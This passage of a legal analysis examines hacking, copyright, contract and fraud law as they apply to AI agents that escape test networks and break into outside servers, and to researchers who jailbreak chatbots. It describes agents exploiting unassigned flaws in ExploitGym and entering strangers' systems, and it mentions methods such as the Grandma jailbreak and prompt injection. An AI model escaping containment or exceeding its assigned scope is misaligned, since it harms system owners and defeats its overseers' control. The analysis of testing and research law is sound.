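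Courts may not keep using the source of the commands as the test. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that the decision invites courts to examine exactly how providers help their users, and that a provider that crosses some undefined line will become the legally relevant actor. He expects inconsistent outcomes and high defence costs. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, would instead ask on whose behalf the agent was acting. An agent carrying out a user's task would normally share that user's right of access, unless the provider was using the session for its own purposes. In the Marlow case the agent was acting for the AI company, which had no right of access to share. Wu's approach therefore also points to the company as the accessor, but it leaves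 the question of intent open.

### Intent when nobody chose the break-in

Stockopedia reported that at the oral argument in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not have to answer. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity, explains that AI intent was irrelevant because Perplexity's Assistant was a tool that users operated.

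If an agent is a tool, the reasoning in its transcripts, which the nonprofit LASST quotes against OpenAI, does not record anyone's state of mind. A plaintiff may still be able to use it as evidence of what staff knew, but only if someone read it at the time.

**United States v. Morris** is the leading case on a program that did more than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet, partly to show how weak its security was. He meant the program to use little of any machine's capacity, but it copied itself faster than he expected, and computers at universities and military sites stopped working. Morris argued that he had not intended the damage. In 1991 a federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction, holding that the law required intent only for the access, not for the damage. His sentence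 was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Under *Morris*, the AI company could not defend itself against a charge under section 1030(a)(5)(C) by showing that nobody wanted Marlow to suffer damage. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), goes further and treats the case as support for CFAA liability over escaped agents. It also cites *Bowen v. Porsche*, in which a court found that car owners had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage that the manufacturer had not intended. But Morris designed his program to enter machines on which he had no account, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to its customers' cars, whereas the engineer meant the agent to enter only the company's own machines. According to a Senate report cited by the *Morris* court, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally"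 in 1986 partly to protect people who accidentally got into somebody else's files.

Cohen and colleagues rely most on section 1030(a)(5)(B), because it mentions recklessness. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off safeguards and gives a capable hacking agent even restricted access to the internet. But this offence also requires intentional access, and recklessness applies only to the damage that follows. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, makes the same objection. Voss is a software developer and not a lawyer, but the wording of the statute supports the point, since it contains no offence of recklessly entering a computer. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not mention access, but it requires intentional damage, which fits what happened even less.

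In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues write that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make an investigation more likely, but a president cannot change the elements of an offence by setting enforcement priorities.

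The Justice Manual, the Justice Department's handbook for federal prosecutors, requires them to prove that a defendant knew, at the time of the conduct, the facts that made the access unauthorised. This is departmental guidance and does not bind courts, state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, although Johnson describes it as what the law specifies. A judge would probably still read "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" in much the same way, because someone who thinks a machine is their own does not intend unauthorised access to it.

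The crucial fact in the Marlow case is that the server belonged to somebody else. The engineer did not know this in the evening, and learning it from the log the next morning does not change that. If the engineer had seen it in the log at nine that evening and gone home anyway, the remaining defence would be that failing to stop a program is not an act of access. That defence would be weak if the engineer had done anything to keep the run going, such as approving more computing time or giving the agent a hint.

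### Employees, repeat incidents and prosecutors' choices

Former Justice Department officials disagree about whether a company could be prosecuted if its agent broke into another system during a test. Leonard Bailey, who led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. He also doubted that rewriting the statute would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Kiran Raj, another former official, told Tucker that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intention would be hard to attribute to the company. Michael Zweiback, who once ran the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, was more open to a prosecution. He said the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that prosecutors would have discretion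 over whether to bring charges if an escaped agent caused substantial damage.

The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued for liability at a Senate hearing. In remarks quoted by Johnson, he said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce something like an indictment containing a confession. This describes the conduct well, but the legal argument depends heavily on the word "employee". American law generally holds a company criminally responsible when an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, sometimes even if the company had forbidden it. If agents counted as employees, OpenAI's rules against attacking outsiders might not protect it from criminal liability.

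No such rule yet exists for software. Voss reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers this form of liability unavailable because models are neither people nor employees. Voss also describes a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay to attribute an AI system's conduct to the humans behind it without making the system a legal person. They argue that legal intent has always been partly a device for assigning responsibility. A civil court might find that argument persuasive, but a criminal court would have more trouble adopting it because the rule of lenity, which the Ninth Circuit relied on in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, requires judges to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

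Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in cybersecurity and AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. After the second, third or fourth incident, he argued, a company that runs the same kind of test does so knowingly. His argument does not depend on the agent's legal status.

The more tests a company runs, the stronger the case that it knew one would end in a break-in. Suppose that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a break-in, that the runs are independent, and that a company launches 5,000 of them. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. Criminal law often treats people as knowing a result when they are practically certain that it will follow. A company that had measured this rate and still launched all 5,000 runs would struggle to argue that it didn't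 know a break-in would happen.

Even so, this argument faces two difficulties under the CFAA. First, the company would be certain that some break-in would happen, but not where, when or in which run. Car makers also know that some of their vehicles will be involved in fatal crashes, and nobody prosecutes them for intentional killing. Second, the CFAA offences that depend on access are defined with the word "intentionally", and a court may insist on something closer to a purpose. Kajunju himself conceded to Johnson that applying the statute to agents could be complicated.

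Evidence of what a company knew must also concern the right risk, which here is an attack on an outsider. Voss points to a May 2026 paper by researchers from OpenAI and other institutions on ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through flaws it had not been assigned. OpenAI's normal filters, when turned on, blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2% of runs, and it never got beyond looking around in the rest. These results show that agents often departed from the assigned method and that the filters would have stopped them. But an agent that uses an unassigned flaw inside a test is still inside the test, so the 90 disqualified flags are weak evidence that anyone expected an attack on an outsider. The findings would be more useful in a negligence claim.

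In a large company, one team may know that agents have reached the internet while another starts the next run, which raises the question of whether the company knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Courts have been less willing to establish a company's *intent* this way. LASST relies on the doctrine of wilful blindness. The Supreme Court's version requires that defendants believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Telling staff to stop reading the logs because of what they might find would probably meet that standard, but forgetting to test a connection would not.

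These legal questions matter only if a prosecutor wants to bring a case, and the signs of that are weak so far. Tucker reports that FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models in order to commit crimes, while Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. TechCrunch, quoted by Techdirt, suggests that an attack on critical infrastructure would be easier to prosecute, and that the department might be more willing to prosecute if the developer were Chinese.

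In the closest precedent Voss finds, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. If prosecutors took the same approach to an AI test, the person monitoring the agent would be most at risk of prosecution.

### California's broader hacking statute

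CDAFA is broader than the CFAA in several ways. One offence covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or *causes it to be accessed*. Access includes causing input to, or data processing with, another computer. The owner of the computer or data can sue without proving a $5,000 loss. An outsider such as LASST cannot sue under CDAFA directly, which helps explain why it sued under the Unfair Competition Law.

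The phrase "causes to be accessed" makes it much easier to connect the AI company with the break-in at Marlow, because the company started the agent. The Ninth Circuit gave the phrase little independent effect. It acknowledged that CDAFA defines access more broadly, but held that the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and again concluded that it was the user. However, LASST and California are both suing in a California state court, where judges do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state statute.

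The harder word is "knowingly", which in California's Penal Code ordinarily means knowing the relevant facts, whether or not the defendant knows the conduct is illegal. The engineer who thought the network was sealed would therefore have a good defense under CDAFA too. But "knowingly" requires less than "intentionally", so Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents is stronger here. A company that was practically certain its next batch of runs would break into outside systems might have knowingly caused that access, even if it hoped to avoid it.

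LASST also invokes section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which would bar the AI company in the Marlow case from arguing that the agent alone was responsible because it chose the target itself. The company would lose an obvious defense to the allegation that it caused the access, but it could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

California's ban on the defence "The agent did it, so we are not responsible" does less for a plaintiff who has to prove knowledge. A defendant who says "We did not know that the agent was in your server" is denying something that the plaintiff has to prove. Both statements may rest on much the same evidence, and a plaintiff will try to persuade the judge that the denial is the banned defence in disguise. That would be a stretch, because it would turn a rule about defences into one that removes the mental element from CDAFA.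 The ban also applies only to civil cases, so it would not help a California prosecutor.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

The UK's main hacking statute, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, applies if either the accused or the target computer is in the country. It matters for AISI, which runs hacking tests there, and for any foreign tester whose agent enters a British server.

Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data. The defendant must know at that time that the intended access is unauthorised. The offence is wider than section 1030(a)(2) in one respect, because the attempt need not succeed and the intent need not concern any particular computer. A tester in London who told an agent to break into whatever it could find online would commit the offence by starting the agent. In the Marlow case, though,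 the engineer intended only authorised access to the company's own network. The Act itself requires the same kind of knowledge that American prosecutors have to prove under the Justice Manual.

Section 3 covers a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. Impairment includes hindering access to data or making the data less reliable. Causing an act counts as doing it, so using an agent does not in itself prevent liability. Section 3ZA has a similar structure but covers acts that cause serious damage or create a significant risk of it, for example to human welfare or the economy. Its maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in some cases.

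Recklessness in section 3 concerns the impairment, and the tester must still *know* that the act is unauthorised. This makes the offence similar to section 1030(a)(5)(B) in the United States. A tester who carelessly leaves a connection open has not committed the offence, but hoping that nothing would break is no defence for one who knowingly sends an agent into a stranger's server. Recklessness in English criminal law also means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, so a tester who never thought about the connection would not usually be reckless anyway.

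English law may be stricter once an engineer discovers the break-in. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then failed to deal with it once he knew. No reported case extends this to an escaped AI agent, but the facts are similar. An engineer who learned that the agent was inside Marlow's server and left it running would have created the danger innocently and then failed to take an easy step to end it.

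Section 3A makes it a further offence to supply a program intending it to be used for one of the offences above, or believing that it is likely to be. A developer that gives AISI a model without safeguards can say that it expects an authorised test, and an accidental escape is not an offence if nobody had the required knowledge. Giving the same model to someone with a record of attacking live systems would be much riskier legally.

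### Criminal risk in different test set-ups

The American and British offences lead to broadly similar rankings. What matters most is what the staff knew and what they did next.

| Test set-up | What a prosecutor could show | Criminal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, with its isolation checked before the run | An unexpected failure of containment | Very low |
| Network that staff wrongly believe is sealed | A mistake, unless someone suspected the opening and avoided checking | Low |
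| Open internet, with the agent told to attack only a simulated target | Staff knew that real systems were within reach | Low at first, rising after known break-ins |
| Restart after a known break-in, with the route still open | Staff knew how it had happened and could expect it again | Moderate and legally untested |
| Run that continues after staff see the agent in a stranger's system | Actual knowledge while the access was going on | High |
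| Agent aimed at a real system without the owner's permission | Intended access | High, even if the purpose is to improve security |

The last set-up is the easiest to prosecute because the tester deliberately uses the agent to break in. Under the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research, federal prosecutors might still decline to charge the tester.

Restarting a test after a break-in is the hardest case to classify. A company that has closed the route and tested the repair has a reasonable basis for believing that the next run is contained. That belief would probably be hard to defend if the company had only added a sentence to the prompt, because telling the model that its target was a real person made no difference in AISI's replay. The classification also depends on what staff had seen before the restart. If they knew only that an agent had reached the internet or taken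 over one of the company's own machines, they had a warning but did not yet know that it would enter somebody else's server. On the public record, OpenAI's restart on 7 July is in this less serious category, because its staff had found a takeover of the company's own package service but had not yet linked its agents to a break-in elsewhere.

Prosecution is therefore a remote risk for most organisations that test agents carefully on simulated networks. But because of the knowledge requirement, criminal law gives testers little reason to install the live monitoring that would have limited the harm in the 2026 incidents. Someone who watches a run live may see the agent enter a stranger's system and must then act, while someone who never opens the log is usually safe from a hacking charge unless the ignorance was deliberate. A tester that does install live monitoring can protect its staff by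 letting whoever is on duty stop a run without asking permission, and by recording when each alert arrived and how long the shutdown took.

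## Hacking, copyright and contract law for outside researchers

The legal difficulty for a researcher who tests a released chatbot through an ordinary account is that the company never agreed to the test, even though the researcher is unlikely to break into anyone's server. Suppose Anna Weir, a doctoral student, wants to know how easily users can talk a popular chatbot into writing racist harassment. She opens an account, tries several thousand prompts, loses the account, opens another to finish the work, and publishes her results. She never sees another user's data or disrupts the service.

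Approval from a university ethics board does not make a study legal. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) write in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that many academics assume an ethics review also deals with legal risk. They began the paper after planning a study of online age checks that carefully avoided unauthorised access. Their legal clinic told them that the real problem was fraud law, because the study involved showing false identity documents to the systems.

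### Opening an account

Weir accepts the company's terms of service when she signs up, which normally creates a contract. The terms incorporate a usage policy that lists prohibited uses of the model, so a prompt that violates the policy also breaches the contract. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common red-teaming methods, such as *jailbreaking* (writing a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards).

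Later versions kept the restriction, and none gave Weir permission in advance. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 barred users from bypassing its safety mitigations. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited circumventing safety filters but allowed the company to make exceptions for educational or scientific work.

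An outside researcher faces little legal risk when she signs up for access to a model if she gives her real name and pays the normal price. The contract begins to matter when she first enters a prompt that it prohibits.

### Prompting the model into forbidden behaviour

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime. But the CFAA punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer, and prosecutors have argued that a user does so by breaking a website's terms. They made this argument in 2008 against Lori Drew, who had helped create a fake MySpace profile used to torment a teenage girl. A jury convicted her of a misdemeanour, but the judge overturned the conviction.

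The Supreme Court dealt with most of the problem in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Someone who is allowed into a part of the computer does not exceed authorised access by using it for an improper purpose. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and worried that the government's reading would criminalise acts like embellishing an online dating profile.

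Weir is in a good position under that test. The company lets her send prompts and read the replies, and the model composes a racist reply on the spot rather than retrieving it from a restricted folder. A prompt that made the chatbot retrieve another customer's conversation would be much riskier, because she would be obtaining information that the company does not allow her to access.

In a footnote, the Court declined to say whether only technical barriers can close a gate or contracts and policies can too. A developer could therefore argue that its usage policy closes the chatbot to anyone who intends to jailbreak it.

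*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is a good answer to that argument. A group of academics wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or gender by creating fake job seekers and fake job advertisements, in breach of the sites' terms. They sued the government because they feared prosecution under the CFAA. In an earlier ruling, the federal trial court in Washington had recognised "a First Amendment interest in harmlessly misrepresenting their identities", as Xiao and colleagues note. In 2020 it held that the CFAA did not make their plan a crime, since otherwise every website owner could write its own criminal law. It then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. The ruling helped the researchers, but a trial court's reading of a statute does not bind other judges. Because the case was dismissed, the court also never ruled on whether the Constitution would protect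 such research from a hacking law that did cover it.

#### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security research covers only people looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability". Its definition of such research, which Longpre and colleagues reproduce, also requires them to use the findings primarily to promote security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet therefore does not qualify.

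Weir's project fits this badly. She is not trying to make a computer more secure, and although she could call a failed safeguard a vulnerability, most security specialists don't use the word for racist output. An article from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, written by people involved in the campaign to protect AI research, lists discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate imagery among the subjects that may fall outside existing protections for the same reason.

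Another part of the policy helps her more, whatever she is studying. It tells prosecutors not to bring a CFAA case merely because someone broke a website's terms of service, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites. The policy's limit to security research therefore matters mainly to researchers whose access is unauthorised for another reason, such as getting past a login or reading other users' data. An engineer who does this to find a security hole may be covered, but a sociologist who does it to measure bias probably is not.

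The policy leaves Weir open to state charges and a civil suit by the company, but neither threat is large. The company would struggle to reach the CFAA's $5,000 loss threshold, because *Van Buren* describes loss mainly as technological harm, such as corrupted files. The company might be able to count the cost of an engineer's time spent investigating, but not that of a bad news story. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a company generally allowed to take data from a website does not violate California's CDAFA just by taking it in a way the site's terms forbid.

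State officials can still threaten prosecution. In 2021, the governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against a newspaper reporter who had found that a state website was exposing teachers' Social Security numbers. The local prosecutor took several months to decide not to bring charges.

Some outputs are illegal in themselves. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain kinds of content can be a crime even for red-teaming, particularly with image and video generators. Sexual images of children are the obvious example. A researcher who tests whether a model will produce them can commit a serious offence if it does, and neither the company's permission nor the 2022 policy removes that risk. For a text-only study like Weir's, the criminal risk at this stage is very low.

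### Copyright law and the 2024 request for an exemption

Section 1201 generally makes it unlawful to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024). Congress passed it in 1998 largely with copied films and music in mind, but copyright also covers software. A developer could argue that a chatbot's safeguards are such a measure and that a jailbreak bypasses them.

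Researchers worried about this because of the possible damages. A company suing under section 1201 can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing, without proving any loss. If each of 1,000 successful jailbreaks counted as one act, Weir would owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million. A wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime, though a student publishing academic work would rarely fit that description.

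Every three years, the Copyright Office reviews requests for temporary exemptions and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who decides on them. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for AI research. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), he wanted researchers to be able to bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and to share their findings and techniques. The request later expanded to cover research on AI "trustworthiness", including sexually explicit and copyright-infringing output.

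Support was broad by the standards of a copyright proceeding. It came from a group of academic researchers, the bug-reporting company HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote letters calling for protection. NTIA, the federal agency that advises on telecommunications policy and is formally consulted in these reviews, also supported the research. Trade groups for copyright owners opposed the exemption, as they regularly do with new ones.

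Near the end of the review, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) asked for an exemption that extended beyond security and safety. In its letter, it cited a team of researchers who had run only a "small experiment due to the rate limit and account suspension risks". This is direct evidence that restrictions can shrink a study, but weaker evidence about section 1201, because the researchers were worried about losing their accounts and did not mention a copyright suit.

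The Copyright Office made much the same point when it recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, attributing the researchers' problems to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to section 1201. She accepted that research on trustworthy AI was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to protect it. The Librarian adopted her recommendation.

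The other reason for the refusal was good news for researchers. The Office concluded that several common techniques do not bypass an access control in the first place, so researchers need no exemption for them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the list covers:

- jailbreak prompts, and *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions that make a model ignore its original ones
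- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make in a given time

HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* has the usual description of the result in its title. The researchers did not get the exemption, but the Copyright Office officially stated that the law did not apply to most of what they did. Weir could cite that statement if the company threatened her under section 1201, and she would probably win. But a court does not have to agree with the Office, and a judge might see a sophisticated attack on a safeguard differently from a simple prompt.

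The refusal matters more for techniques outside the list. Bypassing encryption to inspect a model for bias is probably still unlawful. The existing exemption for good-faith security research would not help, because bias is not a security flaw. The exemption would often not help with testing a hosted chatbot either, because it generally requires a lawfully acquired device or permission from whoever owns or runs the computer, and the computer belongs to the AI company.

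A full exemption would have stopped the company from suing Weir for bypassing a technical lock. It would not have solved her biggest problem, which was that the company could close her account the same afternoon.

#### The review now under way

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and final replies are due by 22 March 2027.

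There is no clear sign that the AI research petition is back. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, mentions classes on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but none on AI research. It does not name all ten classes, so a related request could still be among them. If there isn't one, AI researchers will probably have to wait for the following review, unless Congress acts sooner.

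The Office intends to recommend renewing the security research exemption. It also intends to renew exemptions that let researchers at non-profit institutions bypass digital locks to analyse large collections of text or film. Gayed reports that the Office thinks this analysis can include compiling data to train an AI model. A university team may therefore have clearer permission to bypass a lock to build a model than to test someone else's model for bias.

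### Losing the account

The company's quickest remedy is to ban Weir, which requires no lawyer or proof of harm. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge how many suspensions were justified.

The paper describes a case involving Midjourney, an image generator. An artist, Reid Southen, found that it would reproduce images very close to scenes from existing films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening new accounts was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. It later changed its terms to threaten legal action, as well as suspension, against users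 who knowingly infringe copyright. Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this version of events comes from one side of the dispute.

Longpre and colleagues examined seven developers in 2024 and found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection offered users any justification of how they enforced their policies.

Companies have also warned people whose questions were much milder than Weir's. In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had emailed users who asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning, telling them they could lose access if they continued. One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in generative AI.

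A ban is therefore by far the most likely sanction. The harm depends on what else the researcher uses the account for. A student whose other experiments rely on the same model could lose months of work. Weir could switch to a model she can download and run herself, where nobody can suspend her, but she would then be testing a different product from the one millions of people use.

#### A suit for breach of contract

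The company could also sue Weir for breaking its terms. She did break them, so her best argument would be that the company is owed little or nothing in damages. A successful plaintiff in a contract case normally recovers what the breach cost it, and Xiao and colleagues put that at or near zero in most cases where a researcher has not seriously damaged the service. A few thousand prompts cost a large developer very little to process, and Weir paid for her subscription.

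The company's larger loss would be to its reputation after she publishes, and courts have been reluctant to let plaintiffs recover that kind of loss through a contract claim. The best example is the lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected posts from the platform for reports on hate speech. X said the reports had driven advertisers away. In 2024, a federal court in California dismissed the case, applying a state law against lawsuits that aim to punish public advocacy, and refused to let X recover its reputational losses. X appealed.

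Because the likely damages are so small, it can be rational for researchers to break the terms deliberately. Lawyers are not allowed to advise a client to commit a crime, but they can say that a term is probably unenforceable, that the company is unlikely to act on it, or that the research is worth the risk. Xiao and colleagues recommend that researchers have this conversation with a lawyer. They compare researchers to newspapers, which would have to publish nothing to avoid all risk.

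This reasoning works better for people who can afford a lawyer. A suit for contract damages is improbable, but it could ruin a researcher financially even if it fails. Defending one successfully can cost more than a doctoral student earns in several years, and not every state has a law like California's, which can end such a case early and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees.

### Opening a second account

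Weir is banned after finishing two-thirds of her prompts. The Copyright Office has said that opening another account does not violate section 1201, but the ban makes her position under the CFAA noticeably worse.

The leading case is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered users' social media contacts in one place, with their permission. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms would not by itself have violated the CFAA, but that Power's access after the letter was without authorisation. Under a similar Justice Department policy, prosecutors will treat a person's access as unauthorised once the owner has expressly revoked it, for example through a clear written demand that the person received and understood.

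Much may depend on the wording of the ban. An automated email about a usage policy violation might close only that account, especially if the company still accepts anyone who registers. A letter from the company's lawyers telling Weir personally to stay off the service would be much harder to dismiss. If she signed up again after that, she would lose most of the benefit of *Sandvig* and the 2022 policy, because the case against her would no longer rest only on a breach of terms. Prosecution would still be unlikely for a harmless study, but a civil claim would become plausible.

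#### False names and fraud

The company has blocked Weir's email address and credit card. If she gives a false name to get around the block, she also has to consider fraud law, which the 2022 policy does not cover because it concerns only the CFAA.

The federal wire fraud statute is the broadest of the laws involved and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. According to Xiao and colleagues, prosecutors must prove a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate wires, and a scheme that would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded. A deception is material, roughly, if it was capable of influencing the victim's decision. Nearly anything done over the internet satisfies the interstate requirement.

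A false name used to evade a ban is probably material, because the company would have refused the account if it had known who was applying. Weir's stronger defence is that she did not set out to take money or property. She pays for the subscription and collects abusive output that the model generated in response to her prompts.

That defence weakens if she obtains the company's secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that confidential business information can be property. A researcher who uses a fake identity to extract a model's hidden instructions or parts of its training data is therefore more exposed than Weir, even if neither makes money. Courts have sometimes been sympathetic where the purpose was to expose wrongdoing. In *Desnick v. ABC*, a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against television reporters who had sent fake patients with hidden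 cameras into an eye clinic. It reasoned partly that a scheme to reveal bad practices to the public is not fraudulent.

Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to pay the customary price for any service they test. That is still sensible, but it protects them less than it did when the paper appeared in March 2025. Federal courts then disagreed about whether lying to secure a deal is fraud if the victim gets what it bargained for. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* that a defendant can be guilty without intending to cause the victim economic loss, if the lie was material and meant to obtain money or property. Weir could no longer rely only on having paid in full. She would have to argue that access to a chatbot is not the kind of property the statute protects, a question courts have not clearly decided.

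Researchers also lie inside their prompts. In the "Grandma jailbreak", a user asks the chatbot to play a dead grandmother who used to read out dangerous instructions as a bedtime story. It is unclear when deceiving a machine counts as defrauding its owner. The government took an aggressive view in its case against Aaron Swartz, a programmer who downloaded millions of academic articles through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. It charged him with wire fraud as well as hacking, on the theory that he had disguised his computer by changing its network addresses. Swartz died in 2013, before the case came to trial. A false story that only changes a chatbot's answer causes the company no loss, so it is a much weaker basis for a charge than a false identity used to obtain the account.

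A banned researcher would take the greatest legal risk by using a false identity document. In 2025, OpenAI began to require government identification from organisations seeking access to some of its models, so a banned researcher may well face such a check. Separate federal laws punish making or using fake identification, even if the victim lost no money and the user had a good motive. When anti-abortion activists used fake IDs to enter a Planned Parenthood conference, a court allowed a racketeering claim based partly on that conduct to go ahead.

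Researchers who study identity checks cannot easily avoid this problem, because a realistic test needs a convincing fake. Xiao and colleagues borrow a solution from film prop makers, whose props look real on camera but are useless elsewhere. They suggest using one-sided cards with obviously fictional details and destroying them afterwards. They also recommend testing on a sandboxed system that reports only whether it would have admitted the researcher. An earlier team worked from photocopies and altered only the parts of a document that people could legally censor. These measures reduce the risk, but courts disagree about whether using an unconvincing fake is a crime.

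Weir could instead ask the company to restore her account, or submit the project through a programme that invites outside testing, although it may forbid or delay publication. Opening a second account in her own name after an automated ban would carry fairly low legal risk. Using a false name would raise that risk, and using a forged document would make it serious. The consequences would also depend on her status. Xiao and colleagues point out that a graduate student on a visa could have to leave the country after a fraud finding, whereas a tenured professor would have more protection.

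### Publishing the results

American law protects publishing research more strongly than conducting it. The First Amendment covers academic findings and, generally, computer code that illustrates them. In 2010, a federal appeals court protected an advocate who had published officials' Social Security numbers, taken from public land records, to show how badly Virginia handled personal data.

That protection does not excuse an earlier offence, so if Weir forged an ID to get the data, publishing it in a journal would not help her. Courts have also disagreed over lies told to gain access. The Ninth Circuit reviewed an Idaho law aimed at undercover farm investigations and struck down the ban on lying to enter a facility, but upheld the ban on lying to get a job there. The distinction would probably help a researcher who uses a pseudonym to look around a service more than one who uses a pseudonym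 to obtain something valuable.

Publishing jailbreak prompts may also violate section 1201, which prohibits distributing tools for bypassing access controls as well as the bypassing itself. The exemptions granted every three years cannot authorise distribution, because Congress allowed the Librarian to exempt only the act of bypassing. The review therefore could not have given Weiss the permission he requested to share techniques. If the Copyright Office is right that jailbreak prompts do not bypass an access control, a list of them is not a prohibited tool either, and Weir can publish hers without an exemption.

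The company can also learn exactly what she did from her paper, which will describe the prompts, the dates and perhaps the second account. The company can compare these details with its own logs. If she left out her method, the results would be harder to check and the flaw harder to fix.

The closest thing to a legal attack on this kind of testing came in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which the newspaper showed the court examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In a 2024 motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products and had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. Longpre and colleagues cite this as evidence that researchers' fears are realistic. It shows that a leading developer was willing to call adversarial prompting "hacking" in a court filing. But OpenAI made the allegation to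 discredit a company that was already suing it, and did not bring a hacking claim of its own.

There is otherwise little documented legal action against people who test AI models in good faith. The public record consists mostly of bans and warnings, and the best-known lawsuits against researchers concern social media or older kinds of software. Some threats may never become public, because a student who receives a lawyer's letter has good reason to drop the project quietly.

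## Negligence, nuisance and strict liability for harm done by a test

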